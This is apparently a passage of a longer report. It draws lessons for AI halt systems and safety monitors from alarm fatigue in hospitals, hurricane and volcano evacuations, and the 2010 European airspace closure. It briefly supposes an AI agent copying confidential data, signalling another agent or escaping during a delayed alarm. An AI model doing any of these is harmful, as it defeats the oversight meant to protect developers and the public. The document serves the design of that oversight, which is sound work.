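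Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), found a similar asymmetry when an aid made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When 25% of red cues were wrong, the students did not rely on green cues, although 90% of those were correct. They did rely on green cues when only 5% of red cues were wrong. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how they responded to red ones.

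Results differ between experiments. Wiczorek and colleagues cite one by Gérard and Manzey in which a few missed alarms sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of alarms that were true. The Dixon experiment also had only eight students in each group. Failures occurred in half of its trials, and someone watching for a rare danger may react differently.

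Relying less on a monitor can be reasonable. OpenAI's monitoring missed the Medicare breach in June 2026, so staff would have been right to make their own checks while it was silent. But such checks take time from other work, and a noisy monitor added to save staff time may lead them to spend more of it checking by hand.

### Attempts to reduce the number of alarms

Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of ways to make monitors quieter. Six of them give a clear comparison of alarm numbers:

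| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for blood oxygen reduced from 90% to 85% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | 6% had low oxygen for more than a minute, against 2% with the usual limit |
| Wider limits and new priority levels in a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Wider limits and new priority levels in a unit for less critical patients | 43% fewer higher-priority alarms | Not reported |
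| Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of monitors on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deteriorations |
| Daily electrode changes alone | 46% fewer | Not reported |
| Disposable heart-monitor wires instead of reusable ones (randomised trial) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |

The first trial is the clearest evidence against simply widening the limits. Staff heard far fewer alarms, but three times as many patients had low oxygen for more than a minute. Widening the limits moved the hospital along its ROC curve without improving the test. Better electrodes and wires can improve the signal, which reduces false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive.

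The studies that found no harm are limited evidence of safety because emergencies are rare. If staff miss none of 20 emergencies during a study, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Only five of the eight studies measured safety, and most changed several things at once. Paine and colleagues call wider alarm limits and alarm delays promising but unproven.

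Short delays work because many alarms end by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The San Francisco researchers found that 91% of alarms for one sign of reduced blood flow to the heart lasted less than a minute. Doctors treat that sign as meaningful only if it lasts at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have silenced most of these alarms without hiding any case that met that threshold.

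A delay can still be dangerous when an emergency develops quickly. In the oxygen trial, researchers calculated afterwards that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but that staff would have been alerted later to sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

Adjusting alarm limits for each patient could avoid some of these difficulties. A nurse can raise the heart-rate limit for a patient whose heart is known to beat fast without changing it for everyone else. But the Swedish staff said they rarely did this, and nurses at the children's hospital in the 2015 video study needed a doctor's order to change the settings. Removing duplicate alarms would have helped the San Francisco patient whose single condition set off two streams of alarms, though none of the eight studies tested that change by itself.

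It is less clear whether quieter monitors lead to better responses. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 39% of alarms before adopting a manual on handling them and 47% afterward. An effective response meant finding the cause and dealing with it or telling a doctor. Despite this modest improvement, nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of alarms, for example by silencing them without investigating.

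### Automated flags and orders to halt

The daily review of automated flags is the part of an AI halt system most like a hospital ward. Suppose 20 detectors each produce one false page a week, and staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking each one. Each detector's designer might accept that rate, but together the detectors would send about three false pages and take up almost an hour and a half of staff time each day. A developer needs to count the pages that each person receives from all detectors, including accurate pages that need no action. Otherwise an engineer worn down by false pages may dismiss a true one, and the people with authority to stop the model may never hear of the danger.

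Some hospital remedies, such as delaying an alarm, would be risky for AI monitors. If a patient's oxygen level recovers within 15 seconds, the danger has often passed, but an AI agent that connects to the internet for 15 seconds may already have copied confidential data or sent instructions to another agent. A developer can safely delay an alarm only if the suspicious activity is harmless when brief, or if an automatic control blocks it while the monitor waits.

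A public order to stop a major training run might come once a year or less, far less often than a bedside alarm, so the people who receive it will not be desensitized by hundreds of others. Bliss's students learned from experience how reliable their alarms were, but people will see too few halt orders to do the same. A nurse can usually check on a patient within minutes and loses little if nothing is wrong, while a halt can stop a company's most important work for days and leave nobody sure whether it was needed. Evacuation orders are a closer comparison, because people receive them rarely and have to give up a good deal to obey.

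## Hurricane evacuation orders

Officials must order coastal evacuations days before anyone knows exactly where a hurricane will land. Many evacuations therefore turn out to be needless, and some places have had several within a few years. Researchers followed South Carolina residents through a series of near misses to see whether they kept leaving. In Houston, a disastrous evacuation in 2005 seems to have had more effect on the officials who give the orders.

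### Lead time and accuracy

Evacuating a coast takes days. After a definite order, people need about a full day to pack, make arrangements with work and family, and leave, and the traffic then needs time to clear. According to *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States*, state officials hear of a possible disaster about 120 hours ahead, and evacuation plans typically begin within 72 hours of landfall. At that point the hurricane could still strike anywhere along a long stretch of coast. If officials wait, the forecast improves but people have less time to leave.

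*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed evacuations with a model of storm movement based on the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. If officials want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90% will be.

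The false alarm ratio for tornado warnings is similar, but a needless tornado warning takes up half an hour. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that David Abramson, a disaster researcher at New York University, calculated after Hurricane Gustav in 2008 that a week's evacuation cost an average Gulf Coast resident $500, or about $775 in today's money. With a false alarm ratio of 76%, someone who always obeyed would spend about $3,200 for each evacuation that proved necessary. Some people who ignore an order may believe it but be unable to afford to leave.

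Faster evacuations would let officials wait for better forecasts, although researchers disagree about how much this would help. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that in some regions where officials must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six hours saved could reduce the frequency of false alarms by more than 10%. But *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, which used 10,000 simulated storms to study Norfolk, New Orleans and Miami, found little benefit from shortening preparations that take more than 40 hours. For New Orleans, the biggest gain came from cutting preparation time from 24 hours to 18.

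Officials may have to prepare for hurricanes faster because storms can now strengthen within hours. Brian Murray, an emergency manager in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, told Public Health Watch that most hurricane plans assume 120 hours between a storm's entry into the Gulf of Mexico and landfall. His office is trying to work out how to make the same preparations in 60.

AI developers face a similar trade-off. A developer that can cut off a model within seconds can wait for fairly strong evidence if its monitoring is quick enough. But if a developer needs weeks to secure a model against theft, it has to start on weaker evidence, and will more often turn out to have acted unnecessarily.

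### Two orders in one summer

In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha in July and Fran about two months later. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead, so coastal residents had already been through one false alarm when the order for Fran came.

Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed coastal residents to find out whether the false alarm had mattered. The interviews took five to ten minutes and were held at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes the answers of 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach. About 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. If these percentages all cover the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha but evacuated for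 Fran, and only about 3% did the reverse.

Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21% said no and 48% said it depended, mostly on the storm. Only a few of those who said no mentioned false alarms, though one complained that government leaders had "cried wolf too often". More thought their home was as safe as anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role.

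The survey probably could not have detected a moderate effect. Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have evacuated for it if Bertha had not come first. People may also misjudge why they acted as they did, as the tornado interviews by Trainor and colleagues suggested.

Officials seemed to have lost authority. Among people who said their next evacuation decision would depend on something, fewer than 2% mentioned an order from the governor or local officials. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, while 6% to 8% named the governor's office. Dow described a significant fall in officials' credibility, but all the interviews took place after Fran, so the survey could not show how much of the fall was due to false alarms. Residents apparently still took hurricanes seriously but preferred to judge the danger for themselves.

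A hurricane warning is easier to check independently than a warning about an AI system. People in Myrtle Beach could watch both storms on television and see them strike the next state. A company's directors who have stopped trusting the safety team may have no independent source of information.

### Longer runs of needless evacuations

Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, went back to residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach. Six storms had threatened the county since 1996, and all of them made landfall farther north. The researchers had answers from 123 people about what they did each time:

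| Storm | Maximum wind speed (mph) | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran, September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis, September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Repeated near misses did not stop these people from leaving for Hurricane Floyd, the most powerful of the six storms. Some drivers took more than 15 hours to cover 100 miles during the evacuation, but at least 80% of residents said afterwards that evacuating had been the right response, given what they knew before landfall.

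Some people may have grown weary of evacuating. Fewer people left for Irene than for Dennis, even though Irene had slightly stronger winds, and Irene came just a month after the traffic jams of Floyd. Of the 15 people who stayed for Floyd and gave a main reason, four cited past experience. Both observations involve small numbers, and a storm's forecast track can affect evacuation more than its wind speed.

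The group, whose members had agreed to further interviews and then returned a questionnaire by post, was also unusually willing to evacuate. For Floyd, 84% of them left, compared with 62% of Horry County respondents in a separate telephone survey. When Hurricane Dorian threatened the same coast twenty years later, the county's emergency coordinator estimated that between 15% and 40% of people in the evacuation zones had left, according to SCETV, South Carolina's public broadcaster. An official estimate for a different storm is not directly comparable with a survey, but it also makes 84% look exceptionally high.

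A review of research on many hurricanes suggests that needless evacuations have a small effect, if any, on whether people leave the next time. Huang (2014), in *Households’ Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, combined five studies of past "unnecessary" evacuations and later decisions to leave. Four of the five found a negative relationship. The average correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.04. If half of all households had been through a needless evacuation and half left for the next storm, that correlation would mean that 47% of the experienced households left, compared with 53% of the others.

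By the same calculation, the average correlation of 0.36 between official warnings and evacuation would mean that 68% of households that received a warning left, compared with 32% of those that did not. Seeing neighbours leave was almost as strongly correlated with evacuation, at 0.32. An order therefore seems to remain effective after a false alarm, although people who receive official warnings usually live in more dangerous places, which inflates the gap between 68% and 32%.

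*Behavioral Fatigue*, a review written with pandemics in mind, is more pessimistic. It cites many reports of compliance falling after several false alarms in hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides, and of people dying as a result. It also suggests that part of the effect may come from the exhaustion of evacuating. Both reviews can be right if one needless evacuation reduces compliance only a little and a series reduces it more. Huang's average does not separate people by how many needless evacuations they had been through.

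Even a small cry-wolf effect could lead to deaths. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* reports that about half of those who drowned in the 2012 storm were in flooded homes in areas under mandatory evacuation orders.

### Houston and Hurricane Rita

In September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina had destroyed much of New Orleans, Hurricane Rita was heading for Galveston, an island city southeast of Houston. Between 2.7 million and 3.7 million people left the Houston area, according to Click2Houston's *Hurricane Rita* (2013). Local governments had no evacuation zones to set who should leave first, and even people well inland left. The storm then turned right and missed Galveston. It broke windows and cut power in Houston but did no major damage there.

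Public Health Watch reports that 107 people died during the Hurricane Rita evacuation, many of them from heatstroke and dehydration, while the storm killed six Texans. The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations* describes a bus that had been carrying nursing-home residents for more than 14 hours when it caught fire, killing 23. Other counts are lower. Risk and Resilience Hub's early account, *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita*, says news reports had linked at least 60 deaths to the evacuation, still ten times the number killed by the storm.

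Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Affecting Households’ Evacuation Departure Timing*, found that coastal Texans left an average of 46 hours before landfall and inland Texans 34 hours before. Coastal residents had less than 12 hours to get away before inland traffic got in their way. The National Hurricane Center issued its hurricane warning 41 hours before landfall, after the average coastal household had left.

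Many people evacuated without being ordered to. Galveston County's chief executive never called for a county-wide evacuation, and one resident told Public Health Watch that television coverage and memories of Katrina had driven people onto the roads. Most of Houston did not need to evacuate, but the evacuation would have been a disaster even if the forecast had been right, because the hurricane could have caught people in their cars.

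Officials therefore learned from Rita not only about forecasts but also that evacuation itself did much more harm than they had assumed. Under the cost-loss rule, that justifies a higher threshold for ordering one, even if nobody's trust in forecasts has changed. It is a mistake to call this a cry-wolf effect, because officials who raise the threshold for this reason are responding reasonably to new information rather than losing their nerve.

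### Obeying the next order and giving it

After Rita, Houston and its neighbours tried to make evacuations smaller and less dangerous. The regional council and its 13 counties mapped evacuation routes and zones based on ZIP codes, so that the people nearest the coast could leave first. For Hurricane Ike in 2008, officials ordered people out of coastal areas and asked most people inland to stay where they were. As a result, the evacuation was much smaller than Rita's.

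Some residents are still wary. Chris Jones, who left Galveston in 2005 with a grandfather dependent on oxygen, told Public Health Watch that evacuation can be "just as bad as the storm" and that he might not go again. Others in the same article would leave for a serious hurricane. The interviews are too few to show how many people would obey an order, but the residents' doubts are mainly about the journey, which better planning could improve.

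Officials can also be reluctant to order evacuations. Jesse Ryholt, Galveston County's emergency coordinator, said it would "really, really take a lot" for the county to order a mass evacuation. The county has not needed one since the new maps came out, so nobody can yet say whether it is too reluctant. If it is, residents who would have obeyed an order will not receive one.

Officials have more reason than residents to avoid repeating a needless evacuation, because whoever gave the order may be blamed for every household's bad journey. Similarly, executives at an AI company who were blamed for the last halt could become reluctant to order another, even if engineers would still stop work promptly.

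South Carolina's record shows that such reluctance is avoidable. Its governor ordered an evacuation for Hurricane Fran only weeks after the false alarm over Hurricane Bertha. After the chaotic evacuation for Floyd, the governor apologised, and by the following June the state had made the plans and road improvements needed to use every lane of the main highway for traffic leaving the coast. The state was still ordering evacuations in 2019, when it told its beach communities to leave ahead of Dorian.

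### The decision not to evacuate for Harvey

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey came ashore well southwest of Houston, then stalled and flooded the city with days of rain. Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, did not order a general evacuation. He argued that putting millions of people on the roads would be dangerous, and officials cited what had happened during Rita. *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States* puts Harvey's death toll at 171. According to *Did Harvey Learn from Katrina?*, over half the deaths occurred in Houston and Harris County.

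This was not necessarily a missed alarm caused by an earlier false one, because flooding from rain calls for a different response from a storm surge, in which the wind drives the sea ashore. A surge threatens low-lying land near the coast, which officials can map in advance, and people can escape it by going a fairly short distance inland. Rain can flood scattered neighbourhoods across a whole city and the roads out of it. Many residents are safer in a dry house, or on an upper floor, than in a car.

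A rough calculation supports Turner. If Rita's evacuation killed 107 of the 2.7 million to 3.7 million people who left, it killed about 29 to 40 per million. At that rate, evacuating three million people before Harvey would have killed between 87 and 119. About half of Harvey's 171 deaths, or 86, were in the Houston area, so the evacuation could have killed as many people as it saved even if it had prevented all of them. Better planning and cooler weather would have made it safer, but flooded highways could have made it much more dangerous.

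The calculation does not justify keeping everyone at home. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, warns against treating full evacuation and sheltering in place as the only choices. Some smaller evacuations took place during Harvey. To show that officials should have ordered more, a critic would need to identify neighbourhoods where officials could have foreseen the flooding and residents still had a safe way out.

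Rita was a good reason not to evacuate Houston ahead of a rainstorm, but it would not justify keeping people on Galveston Island ahead of a major surge. Staying there could be fatal, and the new zones are meant to keep inland traffic out of the islanders' way. AI developers could similarly draw too broad a lesson from an expensive halt. If stopping all work over a faulty monitor proved wasteful, they would have reason to respond more narrowly to the next monitor alert, but that experience would be little help in deciding whether to halt when a model might be able to escape.

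Surveys of residents cannot detect an official's reluctance to order evacuations. Dow and Cutter could ask people how they had responded to an order, but there is no response to measure when an official decides against giving one. Similarly, a developer that records only how quickly staff carry out halts would miss its leadership's reluctance to order them. It would also need to record each recommendation to halt that the leadership declined, and the reason.

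## Volcano evacuations in Guadeloupe and Colombia

A restless volcano can threaten a town for months without erupting, whereas a hurricane passes within days. Officials who order an evacuation around a volcano have to keep people away from their homes and jobs without knowing when, or whether, it will erupt. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, moved about 73,000 people away from La Soufrière volcano, and no major eruption followed. In 1985 the Colombian authorities did not evacuate the valleys below Nevado del Ruiz, and mudflows from an eruption killed about 23,000 people there.

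### Warning signs at La Soufrière

La Soufrière last had a major eruption of magma, or molten rock, in about 1530. Since European settlers arrived in 1635, it had produced only steam explosions, which throw out old rock and ash. An eruption of magma can be far deadlier because it may send a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash, down the slopes. Officials and scientists in Guadeloupe had in mind the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée on nearby Martinique, the deadliest volcanic disaster of the twentieth century.

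*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) traces the crisis from its first signs. Instruments normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month at the volcano, but they recorded 607 in March 1976 and almost 6,000 in August. The first steam explosion came on 8 July, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect, who headed the French administration on the island, asked them to return to normal life, and by 22 July nearly all of them were back.

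Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a geophysics institute in Paris, said in July that there was no magma and that warning signs would precede any major eruption. On 10 August John Tomblin, who led a seismic research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or one in eight overall. Two days later, some scientists reported that 40% of the newly fallen ash was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that magma had reached the surface.

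### The order and the quarrel

On 15 August Tomblin and two French colleagues told officials that the process was "irreversible" and that people had to leave. The prefect ordered everyone out of the danger zone that morning. About 33,600 people had left over the previous three days, and the other 40,000 were out by nine in the evening, with no injuries. About 2,000 people refused to leave.

The next day, the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tazieff came back at the end of August and publicly played down the danger. An explosion injured him at the summit on 30 August, and a day later he said people could return to work during the day without immediate risk.

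Tazieff was right to doubt that the glass was fresh. Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion, and scientists later traced the glass to pumice from the 1530 eruption. The Paris institute nevertheless dismissed him as head of its observatories in October.

In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged that the direct risk was now low. Officials had been reopening the area in stages since September, and they ended the evacuation on 15 December, four months after the order. Nobody died during the crisis, although nine more steam explosions followed early in 1977, some of them among its largest.

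Hincks and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost $342 million, or about $4,650 for each person who left. The estimate omits uninsured losses such as livestock.

### A false alarm or a bad decision

A false alarm is a bad decision only if the evidence and stakes at the time did not justify raising it. People easily mistake false alarms for bad decisions because they learn the outcome long before anyone re-examines the evidence, if anyone ever does.

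Hincks and colleagues re-examined the 1976 Guadeloupe crisis with a Bayesian belief network, a model that assigns probabilities to the links between hidden processes, such as rising magma, and observable signs, such as earthquakes and gas. Over two days in 2007, seven volcanologists estimated these probabilities, including how likely the ground was to deform if magma had entered the rock several kilometres down. The researchers then entered only the observations available in 1976 and calculated the chance of an eruption within three months.

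For 9 July, the model gives a magmatic eruption a probability of about 30%. By 31 August this had risen to about 40%, but the most likely outcome, at 50%, was still no eruption of any kind. Hincks and colleagues nevertheless call the evacuation "rational and defensible", given how many people a magmatic eruption could have killed. They find the certainty of some scientists at the time much harder to defend.

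The mistake about the glass does not overturn this conclusion, because the model's estimate had already reached 30% a month before anyone reported the glass. Each sign was also weak evidence by itself. La Soufrière in Guadeloupe produced more than 16,000 earthquakes without erupting any magma, while a volcano on St Vincent, another Caribbean island, erupted in 1979 after instruments had picked up only faint tremor in the final 12 hours.

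But the model's figures are only a rough guide. They put the probability of a steam explosion in the three months after 31 August at about 10%, and there were nine. The model did not include explosions that had already happened. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that some of their probabilities may be too high. One of the researchers had worked in Guadeloupe during the crisis and another had later run its volcano observatory, so the group was not entirely detached.

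The danger may have been real. The more widely accepted explanation of the crisis is that magma rose but stalled underground, which would make the evacuation a response to a close call. A rival theory attributes the crisis to pressure in sealed groundwater. No magma erupted, but scientists still disagree about how close it came to erupting.

An AI developer could have its halts reviewed this way by experts who took no part in the decision. It would need to preserve the evidence available at the time and any dissenting opinions, because people's memories of what they believed will shift once they know the outcome.

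The prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 probably made a defensible evacuation order look like a blunder when no large eruption followed. On Tomblin's estimate, seven out of eight such evacuations would end that way, so this outcome was likely.

### How likely an eruption has to be

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, turned the cost-loss rule into a test for ordering an evacuation. It depends on what share of the evacuees would owe their lives to the order if the volcano erupted. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give the threshold as:

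(loss per evacuee / value of a life) / share who would owe their lives to the order

Marzocchi and Woo work it out for Vesuvius, near Naples. They base the value of a life on an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move away from the volcano. Three large eruptions in 2,000 years suggest that someone who stays for 40 years has about a 1% chance of dying in one. The government was therefore offering about €860,000 for each death it could expect to prevent, which they round down to €800,000.

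A three-month evacuation would cost about €8,000 per person in lost economic output, or 1% of the value assigned to a life. Simulations suggest that a pyroclastic flow would cover between 10% and 20% of the surrounding area. Since some residents would fail to leave in time, Marzocchi and Woo assume that an evacuation order would save about 10% of the population. Dividing 1% by 10% gives a threshold of 10%, so officials should order an evacuation once an eruption is more than 10% likely. Nine in ten evacuations ordered exactly at that threshold would be false alarms.

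Marzocchi and Woo observe that a volcanologist may consider a 5% or 10% chance too weak to act on, while someone living below the crater finds it intolerable. A scientist who waits for firm evidence avoids blame for a false alarm, but the residents bear the risk of the delay.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If the order would save 20% of residents, it falls to 5%. Marzocchi and Woo note that false alarms may damage scientists' credibility, but they leave this out of the formula and recommend educating the public. If the lost credibility did as much harm as the evacuation, the threshold would rise from 10% to about 18%.

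Guadeloupe's evacuation passes this test on some assumptions and fails on others. Suppose an eruption would have killed a tenth of the evacuees. With the model's 30% chance of an eruption, the authorities spent about $155,000 for each death they could expect to prevent. With Tomblin's one in eight, they spent about $370,000. The Vesuvius value of a life is very roughly $300,000 in 1976 money, so the evacuation was worthwhile on the model's estimate but not on Tomblin's. If an eruption would have killed a fifth of the evacuees, the evacuation was worthwhile on both estimates. A government that scaled the value of a life to Guadeloupe's lower incomes would have found the evacuation harder to justify.

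Once the probability of an eruption passes the evacuation threshold, officials may still want to wait for the next scientific bulletin. Marzocchi and Woo weigh the chance that the threat will subside against the number of people a delay would trap. By their figures for Vesuvius, it is better to evacuate at once if the threat is as likely to fall as to rise and waiting would stop more than an extra 10% of residents from getting out in time. An AI developer could apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to run one more test before a halt.

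The rule can also show that a measure would never be worthwhile. Only about one in ten of the Vesuvius eruptions that officials plan for would be large enough to threaten an outer ring of towns, so even if an eruption were certain, those towns would face about a 10% chance of being hit. Evacuating them would make sense only if it saved more than 10% of their residents, which Marzocchi and Woo consider unlikely.

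The threshold depends heavily on how long people must stay away and how many would otherwise die. Extending the Vesuvius figures, with the daily loss held constant, gives:

| Length of evacuation | Order saves 10% of residents | Order saves 50% | Order saves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| One night | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

### A year of warnings at Nevado del Ruiz

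Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. An eruption can melt part of the ice, and the water picks up soil and rock as it rushes down the river valleys. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985* recounts that such a mudflow killed about 1,000 people in the Lagunillas river valley in 1845. Strong earthquakes began at the volcano in November 1984, and activity increased until September 1985.

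Scientists broadly agreed about the danger, but officials did not take it seriously for months. Their scepticism ended only with a steam explosion on 11 September 1985, according to Voight's *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990). The authorities then began preparing intensively. Scientists drew up a hazard map that included Armero, a town in the path of the mudflows. But Armero's officials never recognised the risk, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991).

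The government did not order an early evacuation. Voight concludes that it acted responsibly on the whole but would not bear the "economic or political costs of early evacuation or a false alarm". Scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not say when the volcano would erupt. Voight calls the catastrophe a "calculated risk" and attributes it to this uncertainty and to officials' unwillingness to act on it.

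Colombia had almost no experience of managing an active volcano, so an earlier needless evacuation there can hardly explain the reluctance to evacuate. The expected losses were enough to cause it, as they seem to have been when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

Neither the deaths in Colombia nor the quiet volcano in Guadeloupe proves that officials decided badly. But the table suggests that Colombia's threshold for evacuation should have been low. The mud killed most of the people in its path, so if an order could have saved at least half of them, a chance of about 2% of a deadly mudflow would have justified moving them for three months. People who left after the September explosion would still have been away when the mud arrived two months later. But the government might not have been able to keep them away that long, since Guadeloupe's officials were under pressure to reopen towns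 within weeks.

PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* puts the damage from the Colombian disaster at $218 million, which is less than the evacuation of Guadeloupe cost nine years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. A ministry that considered only its budget could conclude that the missed alarm in Colombia was cheaper than the false alarm in Guadeloupe.

### The last hours in Armero

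The authorities had another chance on the day itself, when a short evacuation would have been enough. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), a chapter of the same study, reconstructs the day from interviews and written accounts, which differ on some details.

The volcano emitted a column of ash at about 3 p.m. on 13 November. The regional director of Colombia's geological agency considered this a serious threat and recommended preparing to evacuate. An emergency committee met at 5 p.m. in Ibagué, the regional capital, and named Armero among the towns to prepare. At about 7.30 p.m. the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed its Armero office to evacuate the town. But the researchers found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. Ash had fallen on Armero that afternoon, and a priest and local radio had reportedly urged people to stay calm and remain indoors.

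The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. Officials near the volcano radioed the news to Ibagué at about 9.45. The regional civil defence director tried to order Armero's evacuation during a storm that kept cutting off the town's electricity, but he could not get through. By 10.30 he could hear others on the radio warning Armero that an "avalanche" was coming. The mud arrived sometime after 11 p.m. and killed an estimated 22,000 people in the town.

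Local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters to raise a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. The mayor reportedly thought the mud would move slowly and leave him plenty of time. By several accounts, it swept him away while he was telling someone over his radio that he saw little danger.

By the Vesuvius figures, a chance of disaster of about 1 in 4,500 would have justified one night on high ground if it saved half the town. This leaves out the risk of walking through a storm in the dark, but the danger was far greater than 1 in 4,500 once the volcano had erupted and the rivers were rising. Fear of an expensive false alarm might explain why nobody moved the town in September, but not the failure to evacuate that night, when a false alarm would have meant a few hours in the rain on a hillside.

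The National Research Council doubts that many people would have left on a vague recommendation given before anyone had seen the mudflows. The plan for passing a warning to residents was still unfinished, and officials were due to discuss it on 15 November, two days after the mudflows.

OpenAI's 35-second control for cutting off a model, like the hillside at Armero, helps only if the order to use it reaches someone who understands how fast the danger can move.

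### Trust afterwards

Hincks and colleagues write that the public clashes of 1976 left people in Guadeloupe with less trust in scientists and the authorities. They give no survey results or compliance figures, and they attribute the loss of trust to the clashes, not to the evacuation being unnecessary. Later alerts on other islands, such as St Vincent in 2020–21, would be weak evidence either way, because the people there had not been through Guadeloupe's evacuation.

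Events during the crisis give some indication of how residents responded to a false alarm. The 25,000 people who fled on 8 July soon came home because nothing serious had happened. Five weeks later, fewer than 3% of the people in the danger zone refused to leave. Earthquakes had become much more frequent by then, so greater fear may have outweighed any reluctance to leave that the false alarm had caused. At the end of November, after officials had declared the area safe to reopen, residents of Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre were unwilling to return because ash was still falling, so if they had lost faith in official advice, it had made them more cautious.

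A public dispute among experts could similarly damage confidence in an AI halt, whether or not the halt was needed. A developer that publishes its estimate of the danger with the halt order could include the range of its experts' views, so that a dissenter who later speaks up does not seem to be revealing something the developer hid.

In Colombia, the authorities drew up a new plan for warning and evacuating the valleys, and tried to relocate about 5,000 people who lived too close to the volcano for any warning to reach them in time. They also became quicker to raise the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reported that three days after the disaster, the communications minister mistakenly announced on national radio and television that the volcano had erupted again, and told people along the rivers to leave their homes.

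## Two regulatory halts: European airspace in 2010 and a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021

Unlike an evacuation, a halt to an AI system stops a technology that people may already depend on. Aviation authorities did something similar in April 2010, when they grounded most of Europe's aircraft because of ash from an Icelandic volcano. So did US health agencies in April 2021, when they paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Both groups of regulators had to decide within months whether to act again.

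### A rule against any ash

Jet engines run hot enough to melt most volcanic ash, which can then stick to cooler parts and make the engine fail. Theresa Villiers, a British transport minister, described two such incidents in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010). In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Jakarta and dropped from 37,000 to 13,500 feet before the pilot could restart them. A KLM 747 lost all four near Anchorage in 1989. Both landed safely, but the damage to the KLM aircraft reportedly exceeded $80 million.

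The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore told pilots to avoid ash altogether. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) quotes the guidance in *A history of ash and aviation*: "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid". This was in effect a halt trigger with a threshold of zero. It did little harm as long as volcanoes erupted under quiet routes, because aircraft could fly around the cloud.

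On 14 April 2010 the volcano Eyjafjallajökull began erupting explosively through a glacier, and the wind carried its unusually fine ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Britain's air traffic controllers stopped handling commercial flights in the affected area at midday on 15 April, and other countries followed as the cloud spread. FlightGlobal reported that authorities in more than 20 countries closed airspace, which shut about 300 airports. European air traffic was down 79% at the peak of the disruption, on 17 and 18 April.

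IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted more than 100,000 cancelled flights over seven days. About 10 million passengers could not travel. IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) estimates that airlines lost $1.7 billion in revenue, with daily losses rising from $200 million at the start to $400 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of hotels and other help for stranded passengers, though airlines also saved some money on fuel.

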